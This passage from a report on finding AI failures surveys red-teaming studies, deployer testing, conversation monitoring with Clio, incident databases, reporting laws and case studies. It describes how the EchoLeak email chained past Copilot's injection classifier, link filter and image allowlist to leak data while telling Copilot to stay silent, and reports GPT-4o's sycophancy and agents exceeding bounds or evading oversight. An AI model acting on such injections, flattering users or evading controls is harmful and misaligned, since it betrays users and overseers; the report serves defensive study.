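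This seems right about attackers, but not about failures that involve no attacker. The honest supplier doesn't weigh the cost of an attack against its profit, so making attacks more expensive doesn't prevent the confirmed price rise. For such failures, the work never ends because the firm's suppliers, staff and software keep changing.

### What happens to findings inside an organisation

In *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) asked how product teams receive bad news, a subject Microsoft's report barely covers. They interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or closely related work, including employees of technology companies, contractors and university researchers. They found participants through social networks and asked them to recommend others. Two analysts independently labelled passages in the transcripts and settled their differences by discussion, and the team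 then grouped 266 labels into broader themes.

Testing usually came late. Eleven participants described red teaming that started after the software was built, and four mentioned testing just before release. By then, fixing a serious problem is expensive and means missing the launch date, so the people responsible for the launch have a strong reason to dismiss the finding.

One participant worked on a weather forecasting product with an AI system. His team got into the back end and found that they could pause the sensors that fed the system, an architectural flaw that the defenders could not fix. The team had also produced fake disaster warnings with some entertaining touches. Managers at first thought these might make good publicity, but later they were furious and ordered the attacks to stop. Another participant said that on the fifth day of a test, his boss hinted that the red team should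 let the defenders win.

The email firm's project lead did something milder when he overruled the warning about mailbox permissions because the launch date was fixed. These interviews suggest such cases are plausible. But the interviews give only one side's account, and the managers might have described a team that broke things without proposing a fix.

Few red teams consulted users. When Ren and colleagues asked whom the testing was meant to protect, they got vague answers, such as teenagers or people who believe things easily. One company recruited users, but it picked aggressive ones to act as attackers. Expert advice didn't always make up for not consulting users. A company building a therapy chatbot had psychologists advising it, but users found the standard questionnaires confusing or annoying when they came from a chatbot, so the team had to shorten them.

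Some teams searched only where a regulator might look. An engineer at an online shop said her company didn't want to be the worst in the industry on safety but was content to be second worst. An outside expert received a list of four to five thousand banned terms and wrote prompts to see whether a government chatbot would repeat any of them. At a social media company, a team of four divided a similar list among its members and discussed nothing beyond it. Such lists make the work easy to check, but teams that test only what is listed won't report other hazards.

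Close contact with the developers also narrowed the search for failures. One participant said that red teamers who know how a model was trained tend to look for faults in the training and become less inventive. Another recalled a manager who told the team to skip any attack already described online because the engineers would have fixed it, an assumption that only testing could confirm.

The testers often had little standing. In one government project, six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. More than half of the participants had less than a year of red teaming experience. Ren and colleagues recommend testing throughout development and including research on users, so that findings arrive while changes are still easy to make. The advice is sensible, but the study didn't compare organisations that follow it with those that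 don't.

### How deployers test

*Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 19 practitioners in fields such as health care, law and education, conducted between February and May 2025. Most were in the same position as the email firm, and nearly all built products on models they accessed through an API.

Many practitioners relied on "vibe checks", trying some inputs and judging the answers by feel. Others had collected plenty of test results but couldn't turn them into improvements, because they couldn't tell whether a failure came from the prompt, the retrieved documents or the model. Van der Maden and colleagues call this the results-actionability gap.

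The email firm would have to work out why a summary turned a refusal into an acceptance. The system prompt may put too much emphasis on brevity, the mailbox search may have dropped the last message in the thread, or the model may have misread a polite "no". Someone could paste the complete thread into the assistant several times. If the summaries are now correct, the search probably caused the error. If they are still wrong, the next step is to change only the system prompt. This takes about an hour per failure, and that time is hard to find if the tests have produced 300 failures.

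Van der Maden and colleagues defend vibe checks as a necessary response to systems whose answers vary and whose quality is hard to define, and they would rather make the practice more systematic than replace it. They have a point, since no metric would have shown the email firm that a courteous reply was a commitment, while a buyer reading it might have noticed. But unrecorded impressions are no basis for judging whether the next version is better, and reading a handful of emails gives almost no information about a failure that occurs once in 2,000.

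Nahar and colleagues studied teams at Microsoft through 26 interviews and 332 survey responses. According to a summary by Van der Maden and colleagues, manual testing took up 76.6% of the teams' testing effort, and only 36.3% had proper mechanisms for evaluation. These figures come from a single company with far more expertise than most.

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on 306 survey responses from people who build agents, 86 of them about systems in production or in a pilot, and on 20 case studies conducted through interviews. Among the deployed agents, 74% depended mainly on people to evaluate the output. The paper also reports that 75% of teams used no formal benchmarks and relied on expert feedback or on A/B tests, in which different users get different versions.

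According to the interviews, this is partly because benchmarks for a particular company's work rarely exist and are hard to create. Several teams reduced the risk in other ways, by releasing an agent to their own staff first or having an expert check its output. Some kept an old model running alongside its successor because an upgrade could break the agent. The email firm could use all three measures.

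If all 86 respondents answered the question about evaluation, the 74% figure has a margin of sampling error of about nine percentage points. Every question was optional, so the margin may be wider. A bigger problem is that the researchers recruited through their own networks and through events and an online course connected with Berkeley. People who attend a summit on agents probably think harder about testing than the average deployer. Pan and colleagues ask readers to treat the results as qualitative evidence, not as fixed estimates of how common a practice is.

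These percentages can't show what share of deployers test before release or what share use external testers. "Human evaluation" may mean a red team before launch or an employee who corrects drafts afterwards. A sound estimate of either share would require a sample of all kinds of organisations that deploy generative AI, including those that never go to conferences.

### What self-reports can show

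*Summon a Demon and Bind it* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) is the earliest large interview study of people who attack language models. It contains almost no numbers, by design. Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared. They approached those who were most active in online discussions, then followed their recommendations. The participants included researchers at large companies, students, an artist and an inventory manager at a cannabis farm. The paper lists 12 strategies and 35 techniques drawn from the interviews.

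Inie and colleagues argue that if only one person does something in a certain way, that is still a way of doing it. Self-reports are useful for the same reason. One credible account of a manager who stopped a test shows that this can happen and justifies asking who in the email firm would have the power to do the same. One outdated video component is enough reason to check for old software.

Practitioners' accounts can't show what share of the flaws they found, because they can't include flaws the practitioners never noticed. Suppose a contractor tells the email firm that it found 40 flaws in its last ten jobs. Its account would be the same whether those ten systems had 50 flaws between them, so that it found four out of five, or 400, so that it missed nine out of ten. Planting known flaws and counting how many the contractor finds can distinguish the two cases, at least for flaws of the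 planted kind.

Practitioners' accounts also leave out what their employers won't let them publish and, very likely, the long days when nothing happened. Microsoft's account of its 80 operations is therefore a rich source of ideas about where to look for failures, but it doesn't support the belief that a product is safe because the same team has tested it.

### The dispute over what red teaming assures

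Looking for failures had no settled name when Inie and colleagues began their study. Six participants called it prompt engineering, four called it red teaming, and others called it alchemy or spellcasting. The researchers chose red teaming and described it as a non-malicious, manual team effort to find a model's limits. Many participants said curiosity or play was a major motive. Within a year, governments and companies were presenting red teaming as a central safeguard.

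In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) asked whether red teaming can be relied on so heavily. They examined 104 research papers and six red-teaming exercises from 2023 or earlier, including those on GPT-4, Bing Chat and two versions of Claude. They found no agreement on what red teaming is, who should do it or what the testers should report. Some exercises lasted six or seven months, while crowdworkers and conference visitors had 30 to 50 minutes for a task. Testers with little time kept returning to the kinds of harm that were easiest to produce.

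All six exercises found problems, but only half led to published examples of harmful behaviour, and none ended in a decision to withhold the model. Outsiders often couldn't tell whether the developer had fixed what the testers found. Feffer and colleagues conclude that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater", meaning measures that reassure people without making them much safer.

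The papers also covered harms unevenly. Of the 104, 69 dealt only with harms that people disagree about, such as hate speech, and 19 dealt only with harms that almost nobody would defend, such as leaks of private data. The leaked salary table is a harm of the second kind, so the email firm would find less research on its problem than it might expect from the total.

In July 2025, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta argued in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that AI companies had reduced red teaming to finding faults in models they had already built, and were neglecting the people, organisations and other software around the model. They traced red teaming back to Prussian war games, in which red pieces stood for the enemy, and to military units that challenged their own side's assumptions.

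Majumdar and colleagues want red teams at every stage from the first idea to the system's retirement. At the start, the team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all and what the system must never do. At the email firm, the team could have asked then whether anyone wanted a machine to answer suppliers. Testing of the model would continue, alongside studies of how models, users and organisations affect one another. They concede that this would be hard to coordinate, that methods from cyber security may not suit systems whose answers vary, and that the tools still have to be built. They don't report a trial of the whole scheme.

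The two criticisms conflict. Feffer and colleagues want a tighter definition of red teaming, so that a claim to have red-teamed something means more. Majumdar and colleagues propose widening it to include questioning the business case and planning the system's retirement, but then the claim could mean almost anything. A firm can address both criticisms by searching widely and stating precisely what each exercise covered.

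Practitioners have answers to parts of both. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge the scepticism and agree that tests of the model alone miss important flaws. Their operations attack whole products, as in the video case. But they treat a system as mostly software, which leaves out a busy manager who approves replies on his phone. They would probably have missed the double order of chairs too.

The Microsoft team answers the charge that nothing happens after red teaming by pointing to the rounds of testing and repair it used on the company's Phi-3 models. The red team only identifies risks, and the product teams are responsible for reducing them. Outsiders still have to take most of this on trust, because the report describes a repair in only one of the three cases, the video application. As for definitions, Bullwinkel and colleagues themselves ask how to standardise the practice. They offer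 their five headings as a start but warn that any single framework can be too restrictive. Companies with experience of red teaming had also asked the US standards institute NIST for clearer guidance.

Feffer and colleagues, who are critical of red teaming, found that in each of the six exercises it had revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. This is the best argument for red teaming, and it makes the practice well worth doing, even though finding no failures gives very little assurance that none exist.

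Feffer and colleagues also list questions for anyone planning a red-teaming exercise, and a deployer can put them to a supplier who says that a product "has been red-teamed". The email firm could ask which version the testers had, which safeguards were switched on, how long they spent, which risks they knowingly left out and who was responsible for the repairs. It should also ask who could have stopped the launch. If that person was a manager whose bonus depended on the launch, the firm should ask to see the testers' report as it stood before the manager read it.

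## What monitoring and incident records show after release

Even an unedited testers' report covers only what happened before launch. Once staff rely on the email assistant, the firm can learn from real messages if it keeps a record of them and someone reviews it.

### Staged release and logs

In a staged release, a company gives a new system to a few users first and adds more if nothing goes wrong. If the email firm lets the assistant handle 5% of its 10,000 daily summaries for two working weeks, it gets 5,000 summaries. An error that occurs once in 1,000 summaries should turn up about five times. One that occurs once in 20,000 has a 22% chance of turning up, yet in full use it would happen about every other day. The first users may also be unrepresentative. Volunteers from the IT department, for example, rarely negotiate with suppliers. A staged release is more dependable for limiting damage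 than for finding errors, because whatever goes wrong affects only 5% of the mail.

The firm needs logs to explain a failure. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, say monitoring should preserve technical context, such as an agent's actions and changes to its permissions, and organisational context, such as who approved what. For the double order of chairs, a log of the assistant's replies would contain one correct acceptance and no sign of the mistake. The firm could see the mistake only if the log also included the time when the manager released the reply and the time of the supplier's later email. With those times, the firm could search for every other reply that went out after the supplier had written again.

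Developers review their agents' actions, often long after they happen. During one such review, OpenAI discovered that its agents had interacted with US government websites in unexpected ways, according to Boston 25 News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety*. In October, Anthropic disclosed incidents from the summer, according to the Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026).

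### Why a classifier finds only what it was built to find

Sidhu and colleagues describe several layers of automatic monitoring at AI providers. Fast classifiers screen inputs and outputs as they pass, and slower, more thorough classifiers examine whatever is flagged. Providers also periodically review the logs for failures that both missed.

A classifier is a program that sorts texts into categories, usually after learning from examples that people have labelled. The email firm might train one on 5,000 messages labelled as containing salary data or not, and another on messages with and without hidden instructions. The polite confirmation of a price rise contains neither, so both classifiers would correctly let it through. To build a classifier for unwanted commitments, the firm would need examples of them, and somebody would have to recognise the first one without a classifier.

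Users notice some of the failures that automatic monitoring misses. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. The share may be different for wrong answers, which are usually less obvious than an outage. Complaints also depend on whom the error harms. The supplier whose price rise the assistant confirmed has no reason to complain, and the buyer may not find out until the invoice arrives.

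### How Clio groups conversations

To find problems that nobody has listed, a company can group its users' conversations by similarity and look for groups it didn't expect. Anthropic published a method for doing this in December 2024. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that processes conversations without anyone having to read them:

1. A language model reads each conversation and notes some of its attributes, such as the task the user wanted done. Its instructions tell it to leave out private information. Ordinary software counts simpler things, such as the number of turns.
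2. Another program converts each task description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A standard algorithm called k-means then sorts the descriptions into groups. It assigns each one to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the middle of its group, and repeats.
3. The software discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts, because a small group might identify someone.
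4. A model writes a title and a summary for each remaining group, again without private details. A further check by a model removes any summaries that still contain some.
5. The software arranges thousands of small groups under a few dozen broad headings. An analyst can then browse them on a map and colour them by, for example, how often the model refused.

Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49 at the time. The email firm produces that many summaries in ten days, so it could afford to try a similar analysis.

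### What Anthropic found with Clio

In one large group of conversations, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, so a classifier that judged conversations one at a time would have had nothing to flag. Together, the conversations revealed a network of automated accounts used to produce spam, and Anthropic removed the accounts. Anthropic also used Clio to find accounts reselling access to Claude and a network that used one complicated prompt to generate sexual role-play.

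Anthropic ran Clio after giving Claude the ability to operate a computer in October 2024, because it didn't expect its red team to have anticipated every risk. It also ran Clio in the months before the US elections that year. Most of the election-related activity it removed was ordinary campaign work that its rules prohibit, such as writing campaign material. Since 2025 Anthropic has also used Clio for its Economic Index, which tracks the kinds of work people do with Claude.

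Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to check Anthropic's safety classifiers. A model rated how concerning conversations were, and the researchers compared each group's average rating with how often the classifiers flagged its conversations. The correlation was 0.71. The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31% of conversations in a group about unrestricted role-play with sensitive themes. So a classifier can miss the kind of harm it was built to detect when that harm takes an unfamiliar form. The classifiers also wrongly flagged conversations about job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. However, the researchers treated the model's ratings as correct, so some of these apparent errors may be the rating model's mistakes.

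### Clio's errors and blind spots

The researchers tested Clio's accuracy on 19,476 artificial conversations they had generated on known topics. Clio assigned 94% to the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing, so it misplaced roughly 1,200. The test measured how well Clio sorts topics, but not how well it reveals failures. If the email firm grouped conversations by task, a correct summary of a supplier's refusal would end up in the same group as a summary that misreported it as an acceptance. Grouping them by what the employee corrected afterwards would work better, but only for errors that an employee had noticed.

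Clio is also poor at finding rare events because it discards groups of conversations below a minimum size. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), which examines how private information might leak from Clio's summaries, gives 50 conversations as an example of that minimum. At that minimum, Clio would discard a failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations, since it would appear only about ten times in a sample of 100,000.

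When Anthropic uses Clio for safety investigations, it switches off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts. This makes smaller groups visible but reduces privacy. Even then, Tamkin and colleagues say Clio isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse and can't prove that a behaviour is absent.

### What contracts and missing records hide

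The Clio results published by Tamkin and colleagues come from individual users of Claude's free and paid versions and leave out business customers, including everyone who uses the API. Anthropic also runs Clio on some API traffic for safety work, but excludes certain organisations with zero-retention agreements, under which it doesn't keep their conversations. OpenAI's replays of past conversations also left out enterprise and API traffic. The best public evidence on how models behave in use therefore comes mainly from consumers, and may be a poor guide to how models handle a company's correspondence with its suppliers.

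If the email firm has a zero-retention agreement, it is responsible for nearly all the monitoring. It can see its own messages and what the tools did, but not what happens to the developer's other customers. If the same wrong summary appears once at each of 50 firms, each firm may dismiss it as an accident, and the developer has no records that would reveal the pattern. More generally, Sidhu and colleagues say that no single organisation can see every sign of harm, because the signs are spread among developers, cloud providers and deployers.

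The firm also has reasons to limit its own records. Staff may object to colleagues reading their mail, and replacing names with codes doesn't fully protect them, since researchers have shown that people can still be identified from such data. Deleting logs after 30 days protects privacy, but if the first invoice at the higher price arrives after 60 days, the firm can no longer find out why the assistant agreed to that price.

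### Estimating how many types remain unseen

The formula that estimates what two test teams both missed also works for two ways of monitoring. Suppose that over a year the email firm finds 40 types of failure by reviewing logs and 30 through complaints, with 12 in common. The estimated total is

40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100

The firm has seen 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different types, so 42 remain unseen.

But some failures are conspicuous and both channels will tend to pick them up, which makes the estimate too low. The same results could come from a system with 140 types:

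| Type of failure | Number that exist | Found in logs | Found through complaints | Found in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | 40 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Quiet | 100 | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| Total | 140 | 40 | 30 | 12 |

Here 82 types remain unseen, almost twice the estimate. Ten of the 12 types found by both channels are conspicuous, and this large overlap makes the search look more thorough than it was. Types that neither channel could detect don't affect the calculation, so there could be any number of them.

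The estimate can also be too high if staff complain mostly about tone and the logs show mostly technical errors, because the two will overlap little even if there are few types. Chance alone adds a margin of error of about 30 types either way. The firm must also decide what counts as one type, for example whether confirming a price and confirming a delivery date are the same failure. Since conspicuous failures probably dominate both channels, 42 is better treated as a minimum than a best guess.

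Public records have the same bias. The Loss of Control Observatory, a project backed by the UK government, collects cases from posts on X in which AI systems appear to act against their users' intentions. By summer 2026, it had recorded more than 1,600 cases that year, according to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026). A case is recorded only if someone notices it, recognises that it matters and posts about it, and most of the people who did so were software developers. A collection based on news reports would also favour striking cases, so a large overlap between it and the Observatory's records wouldn't show that the two together included nearly all cases.

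### How the public collections are compiled

The public submits reports of harms and near harms to the AI Incident Database (AIID), and editors group them into incidents. In March 2026 the database held 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). By mid-November the numbers it assigns to incidents had reached at least 1828.

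*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) sorts the 148 incidents added to the database from May to July. The largest groups were scams and impersonation (27) and political influence operations (25). Another 19 incidents involved errors in court filings, journalism and other formal records, and 11 involved agents and cyber security. Many of the incidents therefore involved people using AI to deceive others. A deployer who wants to know how its own product might fail will probably learn more from the last two groups.

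The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an association of mostly wealthy countries, runs a larger and more automated collection. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a news service supplies about 1,000 AI-related events a day. Language models discard the irrelevant ones and sort the rest into incidents, which caused harm, and hazards, which could plausibly have caused it. Models also write the summaries and merge duplicates. In September 2026 the monitor listed roughly 17,000 incidents and hazards, about ten times as many as the AIID. The size of a collection therefore depends heavily on how its compilers search and what they include.

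MIT researchers use a language model to classify the incidents collected in the AIID. *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a test in which two human reviewers independently classified ten incidents. Their agreement on severity scored 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. After the researchers improved the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the reviewers' level of agreement on all five classification schemes. But the researchers had refined the instructions on those same ten incidents, and human agreement is easy to match when it is so low. The tracker's severity trends should therefore be interpreted with caution.

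### Causes and unlisted failures

Public incident records are a poor source on what causes failures. The AI Incident Database hosts several classification schemes, but Sidhu and colleagues note that nobody has applied any of them to the entire database. MIT's causal scheme covers who or what caused the harm, whether it was intentional and when it arose. These categories would not distinguish a failure caused by a bad prompt from one caused by a search that dropped the last email. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) proposes a separate collection with required fields for how an agent failed, because existing collections make such details optional or leave them out.

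*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sets out what a proper investigation would need. Sidhu and colleagues summarise its three groups of causes as factors in the system (such as its training data), factors in the context (such as a prompt injection) and errors in the agent's reasoning (such as misreading a request). Investigators need activity logs to tell these apart, and news reports don't contain them. Developers and deployers have much better records, but outsiders usually can't see them.

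There may be far more incidents than public records show. *AI Round-Up* (2026), by the London law firm Fladgate, cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which agents had exceeded acceptable bounds. The two companies may be counting much smaller events than the AIID does, but the 11 public incidents involving agents and cyber security in three months clearly can't be used to estimate the total.

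Recent research only partly answers how often these records reveal a failure that no list of risks had included. Sidhu and colleagues cite 2025 work by Rao and colleagues that used incidents to find gaps between the risks developers had assumed and the harms that occurred. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) analysed 9,705 news articles about incidents and added four categories to an existing MIT classification, but these cover responses, such as legal action or denial, rather than new ways for a system to fail.

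Classification schemes can hide new failures. In its pilot, MIT had each model assign every incident to exactly one of seven risk areas, so even an entirely new kind of incident would have been put in an existing category. An analyst looking for unlisted failures would do better to read the incidents that fit their categories worst.

### Why counts are not rates

None of the collections has a reliable figure for use, such as the number of conversations or users, so they can't be used to calculate a rate of incidents. If incidents rise from 100 to 150 while use triples, each use has become half as likely to lead to a recorded incident. Booth (2026), writing in *Time*, reports that incidents in the AIID rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. The rise could come from more failures, more use, more journalists covering AI or more people submitting reports.

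Incident counts also depend on where editors look. At least 15 of the 148 incidents added from May to July came from Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton explains that reports of manipulated election videos had led him to search local news and then work backwards through earlier cases. His search preserved incidents that the international press had mostly ignored, but it doesn't mean that Kosovo has an unusual number of them. Such searches also add incidents to earlier years, and Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that the database's totals for those years keep changing.

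Public attention can have the same effect. The Loss of Control Observatory recorded almost twice as many cases in July 2026 as in June. The attack on Hugging Face became public in July, so more people may have been looking for misbehaving agents and posting what they found. The OECD says that incidents have received more media attention but make up a smaller share of all AI news. The smaller share doesn't show that AI has become safer, because it compares incidents with the amount of AI news rather than how much people use AI.

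The email firm can estimate an error rate for its own assistant because it knows how many summaries the assistant writes. If it checks a random sample of 1,000 summaries and finds ten errors, the estimated rate is 1%. It could not estimate the rate from a count of complaints alone, such as ten in a month.

### Incidents that companies must report

In December 2026 the legal duties to report AI incidents fall mainly on developers and concentrate on severe harm.

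| Law | Who reports | What they report | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most advanced general-purpose models | Developers | Serious incidents | Without undue delay | In force |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | Practical start probably December 2027 or later |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of digital products | Exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller report in 72 | In force since 11 September 2026 |
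| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |

The starting date for Article 73's reporting duty is uncertain because the EU has postponed many duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the date when certain deployers of these systems must begin assessing effects on fundamental rights. Article 73 covers the same class of systems, so it will probably have little effect before then. Mondaq's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* describes the deadlines under the Cyber Resilience Act.

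These laws would capture few near misses, meaning events that could have caused harm but didn't. The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious damage to property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. California's definition, which New York has adopted, mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, even if nobody is harmed, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. The Cyber Resilience Act requires a vulnerability to be reported once an attacker is exploiting it, but not merely because a tester has found it.

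The attack on Hugging Face shows how much the duty to report an incident depends on its outcome. OpenAI informed the EU's AI Office about the attack. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) considers it reportable but warns that future incidents may not be. According to Uuk, the European Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they have had and where the EU was affected. Presumably, the required reports had not given it a complete picture.

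A US bill from June 2026 would go further by giving developers of designated models seven days to report attempts by those models to evade human oversight or resist shutdown, whether or not they caused harm (Gladewater Mirror, *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*). Some researchers also want companies to report every incident and near miss, however small. Regulators might then receive more reports than they could read, but they would have a better chance of noticing harms that look trivial individually.

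Deployers may not learn much from the reports. New York opened its online portal for developers in November, but the state's public records law won't apply to what they report, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). The email firm therefore couldn't use that law to find out whether its developer had reported anything.

The firm itself has almost no duties under these laws. Data protection law might require it to report the leaked salary table, but nothing requires it to report the confirmed price rise or the 80 chairs. Other dangerous industries collect near misses systematically, but Sidhu and colleagues find no widely adopted equivalent for AI. The firm could record its own near misses in a shared spreadsheet. Whenever a manager stops a draft that would have committed the firm to something, he would paste it in and note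 what was wrong with it and how he happened to notice.

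## Case reports of failures that passed earlier checks

A spreadsheet of near misses would give the email firm a few lines about each failure, but other organisations have had to explain theirs at length to users, a tribunal or outside investigators. Five such cases are documented well enough to compare. For each, it helps to ask whether anyone had listed the hazard, whether a test for it existed, whether anyone gave a warning, who found the failure, how long it lasted and what changed afterwards.

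### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and agreed with them far too readily. VentureBeat (2025) described widespread reports that it supported delusions and destructive ideas.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, attributes the failure to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, gives much more detail. In the last stage of training, OpenAI scores a model's answers with several reward signals and adjusts the model to favour answers that score well. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also changed the model's memory of users and how recent its data was. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment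 was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, discourages it. But none of the tests before launch measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, and OpenAI had not yet made its research on related problems, such as emotional reliance, part of the launch process.

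The existing automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. The A/B result is the most worrying, because a staged release also relies on real people using the system for real tasks. In this case the users' approval was partly a symptom of the failure. The email firm could make the same mistake if it asked suppliers to rate the assistant's replies, because a supplier would rate a reply highly if it confirmed a price rise.

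Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favourable numbers and launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

The case belongs with the overruled warnings, although these testers were much vaguer than the one who told the email firm's project lead about the mailbox permissions. It could also be called a misjudged frequency, since OpenAI knew the failure existed but had not measured how common the update would make it.

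By Sunday 27 April, the problem was clear from user feedback and OpenAI's own monitoring. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to reduce the flattery and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The failure therefore lasted about five days. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so many people could notice the problem, but in a firm of a few hundred people a similar change in tone could last for months.

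OpenAI said afterwards that it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and that behaviour problems could block a launch even when the A/B test looked good. It also planned an optional early trial for some users, and promised to announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations. The last promise is the most useful to a deployer, because OpenAI had not proactively announced this update, and a firm whose staff used ChatGPT would have had to notice the change in its answers.

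### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can search a user's email and files, so it resembles the email firm's assistant more closely than ChatGPT does. In January 2025 researchers at Aim Security privately told Microsoft that an outsider could use one email to make Copilot leak confidential data. The attack worked if the employee who received the email later asked Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email. The employee didn't need to click on anything. The researchers called the flaw EchoLeak, and its number in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities is CVE-2025-32711.

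*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how three safeguards in Copilot failed one after another. Each depended on an assumption that was nearly always true. A classifier that looked for prompt injections passed the attacker's email because it read like normal business correspondence. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but only in the formats its developers had anticipated. Finally, content on the user's screen could load only from approved addresses, but one of these belonged to a Microsoft service that could forward requests to an outside server.

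The Aim researchers looked for a way past each safeguard in turn and then combined these in one email, so its chance of getting through was close to one. Designers often calculate the combined protection of several safeguards as if they were independent. By that calculation, if three safeguards each stop 90% of attacks, only one attack in 1,000 should get past all three. This holds for attacks that arrive at random, but not for one designed to get past every safeguard.

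Microsoft had known about this hazard for a long time. Microsoft (2025) describes data leaks as one of the most widely reported results of prompt injection attacks in an article on its defences against them. It also reports that after an outside researcher, Johann Rehberger, found a leak through images, it blocked that route and looked for variants. EchoLeak also sent its data out through an image, so the search evidently missed at least one variant.

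Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot*, a post on a security researcher's blog, describes an earlier dispute over a different flaw. The researcher reported it to Microsoft on 17 January 2024, and Microsoft closed the report the next day as low severity. The researcher replied that the flaw would not be minor as part of a longer attack, and in February demonstrated such an attack by extracting sales data. Microsoft then opened an internal case. The episode shows how a company can underrate a flaw by assessing it in isolation, though it doesn't mean that anyone at Microsoft knew of EchoLeak in advance.

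Microsoft began repairs by April 2025, according to Reddy and Gujral, and deployed a full fix on its own servers in May. The flaw therefore lasted at least four months after its discovery. Customers didn't have to do anything, and the flaw was not announced publicly until 11 June. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

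Microsoft reported no known attacks on customers. Aim Labs' *EchoLeak* describes this as confirmation that no customers were affected. The weaker claim seems safer, because the attack also instructed Copilot not to mention the email, leaving the user little to notice. Customers' own monitoring may not help either. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes a related flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, which researchers reported in June 2025. The data left from OpenAI's servers, so a company monitoring its own computers and network might have seen no trace of it.

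EchoLeak is a clear case of a listed hazard with an unknown trigger. It also shows a gap in one of the email firm's favourite remedies, which is to let the assistant only draft replies and have a person send them. That rule would have made no difference, because the data could leave as soon as the answer appeared on the screen. The people who designed the rule would have assumed that data could leave only when someone pressed send.

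Aim Labs points out that customers could have set Copilot to ignore external emails, and that the default settings left most organisations exposed. It also recommends its own protective software, so it has an interest in making customers feel vulnerable. Ignoring external emails would have prevented this attack, but an assistant that answers suppliers can't do its job without reading their emails.

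In June 2026, after the repair, Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) recorded another flaw in the same product that could let an outsider obtain information. On 9 July, Microsoft (2026) told customers on some of its more expensive plans that it would detect emails containing prompt injections and quarantine the clearest cases. This should stop many attacks, but it relies on a classifier, as did the earlier defence that EchoLeak bypassed.

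### Air Canada's chatbot

Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information without being attacked. On 11 November 2022, the day his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked it about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot answered that a customer who had already travelled could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the page it linked to on the airline's website ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt relied on the answer, booked flights between Vancouver and Toronto, and applied for the refund within a week, which Air Canada refused.

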